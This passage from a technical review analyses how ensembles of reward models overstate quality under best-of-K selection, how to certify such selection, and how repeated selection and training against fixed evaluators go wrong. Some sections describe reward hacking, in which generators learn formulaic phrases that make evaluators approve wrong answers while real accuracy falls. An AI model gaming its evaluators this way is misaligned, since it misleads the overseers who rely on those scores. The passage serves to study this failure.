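Afrin and Shihab also compared these results with their theorem by substituting the measured error variance for v and checking how often the largest error among the candidates was below √(2v·log K). It was below for 81 to 99% of prompts, depending on the setting. As they point out, this doesn't validate the theorem. The expression bounds an average, which doesn't determine what share of prompts should fall below it, and the measured variance isn't the same as the variance proxy the theorem requires.

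### All 31 subsets of five reward models

The second audit fixes two of these shortcomings. It measures quality by exact-answer correctness on GSM8K problems, and it tests every ensemble of the five reward models, from single models to all five. SmolLM2 wrote 32 candidates for each of 320 problems, and every ensemble chose from the same candidates. Afrin and Shihab fitted the aggregation rules on 120 problems, set aside 80 for a certificate, and measured the results on the remaining 120.

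They compared six rules: the mean, the minimum, a rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement, the single evaluator that did best on the fitting data, nonnegative weights chosen to minimize error variance, and CARE-SVD, which is meant to separate quality from shared errors. The results below use all five evaluators and 32 candidates. The counts are calculated from the reported shares of the 120 test problems.

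| Rule | Correct answers selected | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 9 | 0.075 | 0.033 to 0.125 |
| CARE-SVD | 11 | 0.092 | 0.042 to 0.142 |
| Plain mean | 12 | 0.100 | 0.050 to 0.158 |
| Minimum | 13 | 0.108 | 0.058 to 0.167 |
| Mean minus disagreement penalty | 13 | 0.108 | 0.058 to 0.167 |
| Covariance weights | 13 | 0.108 | 0.058 to 0.167 |

At least one of the 32 candidates was correct on 44 of the 120 problems, so even the best rules picked a wrong candidate on 31 problems where a correct one was available. Since about 3% of SmolLM2's answers were correct, the mean's recovery was roughly 20%.

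No rule differed clearly from the plain mean. On the same problems, the best single evaluator's share of correct answers was 0.025 lower than the mean's (interval from 0.067 lower to 0.008 higher), and covariance weighting's was 0.008 higher (interval from 0.017 lower to 0.042 higher). The upper end of the second interval would be an improvement of two-fifths over the mean, so the audit can't show that the rules are equally good. Any advantage was too small to detect with 120 problems, on 76 of which every rule was bound to fail.

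The rules differed more in overstatement, which Afrin and Shihab measured after removing prompt offsets. The best single evaluator overstated the quality of its picks by 0.104 more than the mean did (interval 0.067 to 0.144). Only covariance weighting did no worse than the mean, and its advantage of 0.018 could be chance. The cautious rules gave no benefit here on either measure.

Using more evaluators did help. To separate the effect of the number of evaluators from the effect of which ones were used, Afrin and Shihab compared the full ensemble with the average of the five single evaluators. The ensemble's share of correct answers was higher by 0.028 (interval 0.003 to 0.058), or between three and four problems out of 120, and its overstatement was lower by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). If this comparison is also for 32 candidates, the average single evaluator selected a correct answer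 on 7.2% of problems, only slightly below the 7.5% for the evaluator chosen as best. The fitting data had so few correct answers that choosing the best evaluator in advance was close to guessing.

The result may not generalize, because the audit covers only one task and one generator, and its largest evaluator has 7 billion parameters. Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, but this generator fails 97% of the time, so its evaluators have the unusual task of finding a rare correct answer among dozens of wrong ones. Stronger evaluators might share more or fewer mistakes, and a stronger generator would give the rules many more chances to differ.

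### Why inflation can shrink while selection hardly improves

In both audits, adding evaluators reduced overstatement more clearly than it improved the choice. This can happen, in an extreme case, when each evaluator's scores are noise, independent of quality and of the other evaluators' scores. Suppose the noise and quality both have variance 1. With one evaluator and 32 candidates, the winning score averages 2.07. The mean of four evaluators has half the spread, so its winning score averages 1.03. The choice is random in both cases, so the winner's quality averages zero. Using four evaluators therefore halves overstatement but leaves regret at 2.07.

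Averaging pulls the combined scores closer together, which makes the highest one less extreme even if the ranking is as bad as before. Useful evaluators also rank better after averaging, but when they are weak the improvement is slight. A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 corresponds in the normal model to an error variance of about 13 times the variance of quality. Suppose an ensemble of such evaluators has an effective panel size of 1.5. With 32 candidates, the model gives these changes:

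| Error variance, one evaluator | Error variance, ensemble | Fall in overstatement | Fall in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8.7 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 32% | 32% |

For accurate evaluators, overstatement and regret shrink together. When overstatement falls much faster than regret, as in the first audit, the evaluators were probably inaccurate to begin with. Reporting only the fall in overstatement would make an ensemble look more useful for choosing responses than it is.

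### Whether better weights can beat the mean

Evidence from larger ensembles is more favorable to weighting when labels are plentiful. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 judges and reward models to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Weights learned from labels improved selection accuracy over the plain mean by 7.8 percentage points on average and by up to 11.2. This is a best case, because they computed the weights from the correct labels for the same responses they were choosing among. When they used only 1% of the labels, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average.

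Success rates among their evaluators also differed by up to 37.5 points, so there was much more for weighting to correct than in a small set of similar reward models.

Their own method, Weaver, needs few labels. It estimates each evaluator's accuracy from how often the evaluators agree, and it selected more correct answers than the plain mean. The estimate assumes that evaluators err independently, given whether an answer is correct. Evaluators that share a mistake agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, so the estimate tends to overestimate their accuracy. Weaver therefore handles evaluators of uneven quality better than evaluators with shared errors.

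Ramesh and Huang (2026) found in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* that the choice of checks mattered more than their weights. Their system first discards candidates that fail hard tests, such as whether a program runs. It then ranks the rest by a blend of softer scores, using weights that a language model sets for each task. On 150 programming problems with eight candidates each from Qwen2.5-Coder, the first candidate passed 48.1% of the hidden tests on average. Selecting with the model-set weights raised this to 65.6%, and equal weights raised it to 64.3%. Selecting by the share of public tests passed, with no judge, gave 67.6%. The candidates that survived the hard tests had such similar soft scores that changing the weights rarely changed the winner.

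### Stronger verifiers report accuracy, seldom overstatement

Newer systems use much stronger generators and more careful scoring. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce ties by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of keeping only the most likely score. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, 26.7% of comparisons tied when only the most likely score was used, and none tied with the weighted average.

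Removing ties helps only to the extent that the finer scores are informative. In one example, Kwok and colleagues scored a successful and a failed attempt at the same task 100 times. The ordinary judge scored the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times, so breaking ties by coin flip would have picked the successful one about 56 times. The averaged score on the same five-point scale picked the successful attempt 69 times and the failed one 31 times. With a 20-point scale, it picked the successful attempt 77 times.

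Their full method also averages over three criteria and eight repetitions. It reports enough to calculate recovery:

| Benchmark | Candidates | One candidate | Selected | Perfect selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, the three candidates came from three different models. Always submitting the answer from the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, would have scored 76.8%, which is 1.4 points lower than selecting with the verifier. Recovery is therefore still modest even with a careful method, though the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than some of the models whose work it judged.

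Other 2026 results vary widely. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a verifier for Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. On puzzles where the 32 candidates included both right and wrong answers, the verifier picked a wrong answer 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), accuracy improved little with more candidates when general-purpose models were the judges. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, accuracy on MATH-500 was 53.0% at K = 32, 50.4% at K = 64 and 51.0% at K = 128.

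All four of these selection experiments, including the two in the table, measure how often the winner is right. None compares the winner's score with its chance of being right, so they provide evidence on regret but not on overstatement. That comparison would not be straightforward for LLM-as-a-Verifier, because its final score is a candidate's average result against the other candidates, and a candidate can score well even when all of them are wrong.

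Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, does measure overstatement, as the share of answers a judge accepts minus the share that are correct. If the judge accepts a fraction F of wrong answers and rejects a fraction M of right ones, and a fraction A of all answers are right, then

gap = (1 − A)·F − A·M,

which can never exceed 1 − A. On a benchmark where the selected answers are 86.5% correct, a judge that approved every one of them would overstate their accuracy by only 13.5 points. High accuracy can therefore hide a judge that accepts almost anything.

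In a test on LiveCodeBench programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs. Before any selection, 30.1% of the programs passed the unit tests, and the reported success rate, which is the share the judge accepted, was 27.5 points higher. The judge accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs. Together, these figures imply that about 46% of accepted programs were right. Suppose a system draws 16 programs per problem and submits any one that the judge accepts. If all problems were equally hard, the judge would almost always accept at least one. Accuracy would rise to about 46%, but the reported success rate would rise to nearly 100%, widening the gap to about 54 points. Zhou found this kind of inflation under best-of-K selection in code and competition mathematics, without any training against the judge.

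## Certifying a selection with outside measures of quality

A certificate is an upper bound on error or regret, computed from audit measurements, that holds with a stated probability. Scores alone cannot distinguish quality from shared error, so a certificate needs a quality anchor, which is an outside measure of quality. Most anchors also have errors, and their effect depends on whether the ensemble shares them.

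### How a noisy anchor distorts an audit

Suppose an anchor gives q + η, where η is its own error, with mean zero and variance τ². An auditor who treats the anchor as the truth calculates evaluator j's error as e_j − η instead of e_j. Because η is the same for every evaluator, it looks exactly like a mistake they all share. If it is independent of the evaluators' errors, the apparent variance of their mean error is

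Var(ē − η) = Var(ē) + τ².

Disagreement does not change, because η cancels from each evaluator's departure from the mean. Afrin and Shihab call this effect anchor contamination.

It makes a panel look less independent than it is. For example, suppose four evaluators each have error variance 1, their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, and τ² = 1. Each evaluator's apparent error variance is then 2, and the apparent covariance between any two is 1.5. The apparent correlation is therefore 0.75, so the effective panel size appears to be 1.2 instead of 1.6.

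Measured regret rises too, because the auditor's "best" candidate is the one the anchor rates highest, and that rating tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse). In the worked example with K = 32 and v = 1, an anchor with τ² = 1 gives a measured regret of 1.46, while the true regret is 0.61. Measured overstatement is still correct on average, because the evaluators choose the winner without using the anchor.

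If the anchor shares the ensemble's errors, the apparent variance is instead Var(ē) + τ² − 2Cov(ē, η), which can be far below the true value. If the anchor has exactly the same common-mode error, the audit cannot detect that error, as happens with a gold reward model. An effective panel size measured against another reward model can therefore be too large or too small.

### Using two anchors

Two anchors with independent errors remove the contamination. Let their errors be η₁ and η₂, and calculate the ensemble's apparent error twice, once against each anchor. If η₁, η₂ and ē are all independent of one another, then

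Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē),

because every other covariance is zero. Afrin and Shihab checked this on 200,000 simulated errors from four evaluators with a correlation of 0.5, for which the true variance is 0.625.

| Anchor noise τ² | Estimate from one anchor | Estimate from two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

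The simulation made the anchors' errors independent by construction. Without independence, the two-anchor estimate is

Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η₁) − Cov(ē, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

Suppose the ensemble and both anchors overrate long answers by the same amount, h. Each of the four terms contains Var(h), two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, so the length bias cancels. Hossain and colleagues describe a similar limit. Their estimate of dependence between judges was stable when labels contained random mistakes, but they warn that a structured bias in the labels could distort it.

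### A test with two reward models as anchors

Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models as anchors, one based on Llama 3 8B and one on Mistral 7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight responses to each prompt. The rank correlation between the two anchors was 0.42 on GSM8K, where 37% of Qwen's answers were correct, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

The negative correlation is hard to reconcile with the independence assumption. If both anchors measure the same quality with independent errors, their covariance equals the variance of quality, which cannot be negative. Unless the result is due to chance, either the anchors' errors are related or the two models measure different things. The positive correlation on GSM8K doesn't establish independence, since the scores of two reward models would also correlate if both gave long solutions higher scores.

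GSM8K's exact answers provide a check on each anchor. Among problems with at least one correct candidate, the Llama-based anchor ranked a correct one first 73% of the time and the Mistral-based anchor 66%. Both were only slightly better than an ensemble of DeBERTa reward models, the kind of evaluator an anchor is supposed to audit, which did so 62% of the time.

The measured regret also depended on the anchor. On GSM8K it was 3.8 with one anchor and 6.1 with the other, and on open-ended prompts it was 4.0 and 7.3. Part of the difference may come from units, because these regrets are probably on each reward model's own scale. The highest of eight normal draws of variance 1 exceeds the lowest by only 2.85 on average, which is less than any of the regrets.

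Afrin and Shihab had hoped to use unit tests on HumanEval's programming problems as a second exact anchor. The generator failed every problem, so the tests gave all candidates the same grade.

### A certificate from pairs of responses

A variance estimate alone doesn't limit how large an error a search can find. Afrin and Shihab's certificate adds a known range for the errors, which replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption of their main theorem. The developer first fixes the rule for combining scores and a scale, such as 0 to 1 for scores, anchors and quality. The calculation then has four steps:

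1. For each of m new prompts, draw two responses. Subtract the first anchor's rating from the combined score of each response, and call the difference between the two results Δ₁. Do the same with the second anchor to get Δ₂. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the prompt offset.
2. Average ½Δ₁Δ₂ over the prompts to get the variance estimate v̂. The factor of ½ is there because the difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one.
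3. Add a correction for sampling error. Each ½Δ₁Δ₂ lies between −2 and 2, an interval of width 4, so by Hoeffding's inequality the true variance is at most v̂ + 4·√(log(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Call this upper limit v. By Bernstein's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the K candidates has an error above

√(2v·log(K/δ)) + (c/3)·log(K/δ).

Here c, which is 2 on this scale, is the largest possible size of an error after subtracting the average error for the prompt. The first term is the bound for sub-Gaussian errors. The second is added because we know only the range of the errors, not the shape of their tails. For regret, 2K replaces K and the whole expression doubles.

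The certificate still requires the anchors' errors to be uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's error on responses to the same prompt. The guarantee applies to a randomly chosen prompt of the kind sampled, so it can fail consistently on a rare type of prompt.

Afrin and Shihab applied the certificate to the 80 GSM8K problems they set aside in their audit of five reward models. They tested 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and K, with δ = 0.025 in both step 3 and step 4. The certificate was valid in all 855 but always uninformative, because every error bound reached its cap of 2 and every regret bound reached its cap of 1, the largest values possible on this scale.

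The sampling correction was one reason. With 80 pairs it is

4·√(log 40 / 160) = 0.61,

while the median variance estimate was only 0.017. Afrin and Shihab calculate that shrinking the correction to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

The variance estimates may also be too low. The first anchor was the exact answer, which has no error and would have been enough to estimate the variance without the second, the Llama-based reward model. Using both gives Var(e) − Cov(e, η₂), where e is the ensemble's error and η₂ is the reward model's, and the covariance is probably positive. A model that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones underrates the right ones, and so does a weak ensemble, so their errors are correlated even if their scores are not. With about 3% of answers correct, the covariance could lower the estimates by up to about 0.03, which is more than the median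 estimate.

### Why 100,000 pairs would not be enough

Suppose the variance is 0.017 and the developer knows it exactly, so no correction is necessary. For K = 32 and δ = 0.025, log(K/δ) is 7.15, and the Bernstein bound is

√(2 · 0.017 · 7.15) + (2/3) · 7.15 = 0.49 + 4.77 = 5.26.

The second term alone exceeds the cap of 2 and does not depend on the variance. No number of pairs can make this bound informative at the chosen scale and failure probability.

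Afrin and Shihab also used Bennett's inequality, which is tighter. It limits the probability that one candidate's error exceeds t to

exp(−(v/c²)·h(ct/v)), where h(u) = (1+u)·log(1+u) − u.

With v = 0.017 and c = 2, the Bennett bound gives an error of 2.94 for all 32 candidates, so it also reaches the cap.

A different inequality would not solve the problem, because a rare large error can have the same variance. Suppose that one response in 234 is worthless and the rest are excellent, but the ensemble scores the worthless ones 1 and the excellent ones 0. The variance of its error is 0.017, yet it overrates a worthless response by almost 2 points relative to its average error for the prompt. A set of 32 candidates has a 13% chance of including at least one worthless response, which the ensemble would select. A bound that holds with 97.5% probability must allow for this case.

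Nobody would deploy that ensemble, but an ensemble that gives one response in 58 an undeserved extra point also produces a variance of 0.017. With 32 candidates, there is a 43% chance that at least one receives the extra point.

For a single error with mean zero and variance v, Cantelli's inequality gives the best possible upper limit on the probability of exceeding t, which is v/(v + t²). For this limit to be at most δ/K, the variance must be at most roughly δt²/K. The next table compares this requirement with the one from Bennett's inequality. The last row requires every error to be smaller than 0.5 in absolute value, so its first figure comes from Chebyshev's inequality, the two-sided counterpart of Cantelli's.

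| Goal with K = 32 | Variance needed, best inequality | Variance needed, Bennett |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound below 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0012 |
| Error bound below 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0000005 |
| Regret bound below 1 | 0.0002 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

Bennett's inequality works poorly here because it is designed for sums of many errors, and this problem concerns single errors. Even with the better inequality and a v̂ of zero, the developer would need about 3 million pairs to bring the Hoeffding correction below 0.0031. Sharper corrections would require fewer pairs, but the true variance would still have to be several times smaller than 0.017.

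Another difficulty with the regret bound is that quality on GSM8K is 0 or 1, so the regret on any problem is also 0 or 1. With all five evaluators and 32 candidates, each of the six rules missed an available correct answer on 26 to 29% of the test problems. A regret bound below 1 would be wrong on all of those problems, so it could not hold with 95% probability. The useful thing to certify in this setting is how often selection misses a correct answer.

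### What a tail assumption would add

If the errors were sub-Gaussian with a variance proxy of 0.017, the second term of the Bernstein bound would disappear. The error bound for 32 candidates would then be 0.49, which is informative, but the regret bound would be 1.03, still above the cap. This assumption about the errors is hard to justify.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes the standard way to estimate how heavy a tail is. The analyst keeps only the values above a high threshold and fits a distribution to them with a shape parameter ξ, which is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. With n values above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√n. Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has ξ = 0.1. Distinguishing that from zero at two standard errors takes at least 400 values above the threshold,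 or 40,000 responses if the threshold is the top 1%. Each response needs a quality label because the analyst is estimating the tail of the errors, not of the scores.

Even an exact estimate of ξ = 0 would not establish the assumption, because normal, Laplace and lognormal distributions all have ξ = 0 but affect best-of-K selection differently. Gui and colleagues prove that when quality is bounded and errors are independent of it, the winner's quality approaches the best possible value as K grows if the errors are normal. If the errors are Laplace, with tails that shrink exponentially, the winner's quality levels off below that value. If they are lognormal, it eventually returns to the average quality of unselected responses.

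### Labeling the winners

A developer can avoid the question of tails by checking the selected responses directly. Suppose the developer wants to show that the winner of 32 candidates is overrated by more than 0.5 on at most 2.5% of prompts. If they label the winners for 146 randomly chosen prompts and find none overrated by that much, the claim holds with 97.5% confidence, because 0.975¹⁴⁶ is just below 0.025.

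Labeling ordinary responses instead would take many more labels. The chance of a large error in each response would have to be at most 0.025/32, so the developer would need about 4,700 labeled responses to different prompts, none with a large error. Labeling winners takes fewer labels because each winner has already been selected from 32 candidates by score, which favors errors that raise the score. But the result covers only the tested system. If the developer doubles K or changes the generator, the old winners no longer represent the new ones, though the 4,700 ordinary labels could still support a weaker claim about a larger K.

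Labeling the winners measures their quality but not their regret, which also depends on the best candidate. To show that selection is worthwhile, it is enough to also label one random candidate per prompt and compare it with the winner. If quality lies between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding correction to the average gain is 0.1 with about 740 prompts.

Where a program can check every candidate, the developer can also measure regret. In the GSM8K audit, selecting by the plain mean missed an available correct answer on 32 of 120 problems. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of 0.36 on the rate of such misses, with 97.5% confidence. This result is far from good, but it is informative and requires neither a second anchor nor an assumption about tails.

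Gui and colleagues used labeled candidates to choose K. They studied 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate in six combinations, all on the Python programming problems of MBPP+. In one of these, selecting from 32 candidates with the reward model Nemotron-340B lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points compared with not selecting.

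They then used half of the prompts to choose a limit on K and tested it on the other half. The limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.85 points across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as the special statistic did, so a developer may not need that statistic to find the bad combinations. Choosing the limit still requires labels for the responses that the reward model ranks highest.

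### Exact checks and their gaps

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) obtained useful certificates from only 151 labeled problems. Their system draws 32 solutions to a MATH-500 problem and groups them by final answer. One model translates the four most common answers into statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the system searches for proofs. The system picks the most common proved answer, but accepts it only if enough of the 32 solutions agree with proved answers and no unproved answer is too common. Otherwise it gives no answer.

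To certify the system, they aimed to show with 95% confidence that at most 15% of its accepted answers are wrong. They counted the mistakes by checking accepted answers against the known correct ones, then applied the Clopper–Pearson method, correcting for having tried 125 settings of the acceptance rule. With a translation model specialized in theorem proving, certification succeeded on 17 of 20 random splits of the data. The system accepted about 48% of problems, and 98% of its accepted answers were correct. With a less specialized model, which led to proofs for only 28% of problems, certification succeeded on none of the splits.

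The labels were essential because a valid proof can be about the wrong statement. In a manual check of 45 examples, Bourigault and colleagues found statements that were true but irrelevant. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. They estimate that about 43% of the less specialized model's proved statements were faithful to the problem. The certificate remains valid because it depends on the known answers, not on the proofs. Exact checks are therefore better for selecting answers than for replacing labels, unless someone has confirmed that they check the right thing.

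The proofs also may not have been necessary. The most common of the 32 answers was right on about 91% of problems. If it was wrong on 14 of the 151 labeled problems, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its error rate would be about 14% with 95% confidence. Choosing the most common answer would then meet the same goal while answering every problem. Proofs are more useful when a developer wants a much lower error rate and can accept a system that often gives no answer.

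### Why judges cannot replace most of the labels

Human labels are expensive, so a natural idea is to label a few winners and have a judge rate the rest. The labels reveal the judge's average bias, which the developer subtracts from its ratings. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much this can save. For right-or-wrong quality, if r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the method can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most

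1 / (1 − r²),

even with unlimited free verdicts. They prove that no other unbiased method does better without further assumptions about the prompts.

Their main result applies when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case r² is at most ½, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. This limit holds even when agreement is high. For example, when 95% of winners are correct, a judge that approves a random 99% of responses agrees with the labels about 94% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which winners are wrong.

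In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, the saving was usually well below a factor of two. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering, and it rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model.

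Best-of-K selection reduces the saving if the developer reuses the selection scores. The winners all have high scores, so their scores vary little and predict quality poorly. In the normal model with K = 32 and v = 1, the squared correlation between score and quality is 0.50 among all responses but only about 0.19 among winners. The largest possible saving therefore falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.2. Scores from a judge that wasn't used in the selection could save more, as long as that judge doesn't share the errors that helped the winners get chosen.

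## Repeated selection and training against the same evaluators

Many systems search in rounds, using the scores of each round's candidates to decide what to try next, for example by revising the highest-scoring response so far or training the generator to write more like it. Later candidates then depend on the evaluators' earlier mistakes as well as on the quality of earlier candidates.

### When the fixed-K bounds survive

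Corollary 8 of Afrin and Shihab gives a condition under which their bounds for a fixed number of candidates also cover such a search. Let z_k be the evaluators' mean error on candidate k, and let the history contain all earlier candidates, scores and random choices. For some fixed v, every candidate k and every real λ must satisfy

E[exp(λ·z_k) | history] ≤ exp(λ²v/2).

This is the original sub-Gaussian assumption, applied again before each new candidate. Whatever has happened so far, the next error must average zero and large errors must be rare. If the average were some μ > 0, the left side would be about 1 + λμ for small positive λ, which exceeds the right side. If the condition holds, so do all four bounds, with K equal to the total number of candidates. Averaging the condition over all possible histories gives the original assumption for each candidate, and the rest of the original proof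 does not require the candidates to be independent.

Some searches could plausibly meet this condition. For example, a system might ask for a geometric proof after several algebraic ones score badly, which meets the condition if the evaluators judge both kinds equally well. Revising the best response so far usually breaks the condition, because a winner tends to have a positive error and a revision keeps part of it. Suppose each revision changes quality and error by independent normal amounts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the system keeps the highest-scoring of eight revisions per round. By the formulas from the worked example, each round adds 1.01 to quality and 1.01 to error on average. After ten rounds, overstatement averages 10.1, while the bound for 80 candidates with v = 1 is 2.96. Quality has also risen by 10.1 on average, so the search is still worthwhile, but the score has risen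 twice as much.

### A generator that learns a phrase

Training can break the condition in a more harmful way. In the earlier rare-flaw example, every evaluator gives the worthless 1% of responses a score of 1 and gives the rest their true scores. Suppose those flawed responses contain no answer, only a statement that the answer is correct.

A developer draws eight responses to each of many prompts, keeps the highest-scoring one for each prompt, and then trains the generator to imitate the kept responses. If the imitation is perfect, the trained generator uses the phrase as often as it appears in the kept responses. The table describes the trained generator's unselected responses.

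| Rounds of training | Responses with the phrase | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The first round produces a real improvement, but the next two undo it while the score keeps rising. For the untrained generator, the variance proxy is 0.107, and the theorem limits the expected overstatement of the best-scoring of 24 candidates to 0.83. The actual figure is 0.21. If the developer instead draws the candidates in three groups of eight and trains the generator after each of the first two, the best-scoring of the 24 has an average overstatement of 0.997, well above the limit. The bound fails because the average error rises above its original level, by 0.07 for the second group and 0.46 for the third.

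Training also reduces the number of responses the evaluators must score to carry out a large search. A response from the once-trained generator has the same distribution as the best of eight original responses, so the best of eight such responses is like the best of 64 original ones. After three rounds, an unselected response is like the best of 512 original responses, though the evaluators have scored only 24 responses per prompt.

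### An ensemble that agreed on wrong answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed a real generator learning such phrases. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K math problems without showing it the answers. They asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" about each solution and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. The generator wrote six solutions per problem, and training made the ones with above-average reward more likely.

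At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. When the generator served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. But when Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or adding phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

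They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the generator itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the ensemble's reward rose. The generator had learned templates that most of the evaluators rewarded.

This failure is more informative because averaging logarithms is already a cautious rule, under which one confident objection could have outweighed three approvals. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average logarithm is −1.23, worse than the −0.69 from four evaluators at 0.5. However, the ensemble was not very diverse, and one member changed along with the generator. Accuracy had also declined when SmolLM3 was the only evaluator. The experiment doesn't rule out that larger or more varied evaluators would have delayed the failure.

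Including the correct answer in a small share of evaluation prompts helped more than adding three evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer and declined only slightly when 1% did. The logarithm may be part of the reason, since an evaluator shown the correct answer can give a wrong solution a very large penalty.

### Reusing the same test items

Repeated selection can also exploit a test set scored without a judge. In each generation of Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, the model proposes four rewrites of its own instructions, the loop scores them on n test items, and the best rewrite replaces the current instructions if it scores higher. The scoring is exact, but when n is small, some instructions score higher by luck.

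Their formula for the best rewrite's measured gain minus its true gain is

overstatement = (1 − h)·σ·M_K + E[c],

where σ² = s² + e² and h = s²/σ². Here s² is the variance of the rewrites' true effects, and e² is the variance of the measurement error specific to each rewrite. The error c is common to all the rewrites in a generation, because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. On fresh items c averages zero, and with s² = 1 and e² = v the formula becomes the v·M_K/√(1+v) of the worked example. If s is 7 percentage points and e is 5.6, a plausible value for 16 items, the best of four rewrites looks 3.6 points too good. With 256 items e drops to 1.4 and the overstatement to 0.3.

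Accepting only apparent improvements adds to this. Suppose a rewrite makes the system 5 points worse, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The loop accepts the rewrite only when the error exceeds 5 points, and when it does, the error averages 7.6. The log then shows an average gain of 2.6 points for a change that made the system 5 points worse. In Hu and Tang's detailed runs with several Qwen models, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved the system.

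When the loop reuses its items, c no longer averages zero, because the current instruction won partly by luck on those items. A new rewrite has to beat that inflated score, which can block harmful rewrites and perhaps some good ones. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in. With 16 items, first-generation replacements overstated their gain by 9.1 points, compared with 9.0 from the model. Replacements of an instruction already selected on the same items overstated it by only 5.2 points, where the formula for fresh items gives 9.7. The inflation still accumulates, because each replacement adds to it. It averaged 7.6 points in generations 1 to 3 and 13.6 in generations 11 to 20. With 256 items, it averaged 1.7 points in the later generations.

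### Acceptance rules did not rescue the loops

Hu and Tang fixed their main hypotheses before running eight loops in each of four settings. Two settings used TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer they seek. One used Banking77, where the task is to identify what a bank customer wants, and one used GSM8K. They measured true accuracy on 600 separate items. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score exceeded its true accuracy by an average of 13 to 20 points, depending on the setting. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

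They compared the greedy rule, which accepts any measured gain, with three stricter ones. McNemar's test accepts a rewrite only if its advantage is significant at the 5% level. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The Bayes gate uses a pilot run to estimate how good rewrites usually are, and accepts one only if its expected true gain is positive. The table gives the gain in true accuracy over the starting instruction, in percentage points. Model sizes, in billions of parameters, are in parentheses.

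| Rule and number of items | TREC (1.5B) | TREC (7B) | Banking77 (1.5B) | GSM8K (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 16 | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar, 16 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm, 16 | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayes gate, 16 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |
| Greedy, 256 | 24.2 | 20.4 | −0.5 | 3.1 |

No stricter rule reliably beat greedy acceptance. Across the four settings, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below it (95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above). Using more items clearly helped on TREC but not elsewhere. However, when decisions were tested in isolation on 16 fresh items, the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better per decision than the greedy rule, which made the system worse on average. One explanation is that in whole runs the current instruction's score is inflated, so the greedy rule already rejects some of the changes that the gate would reject.

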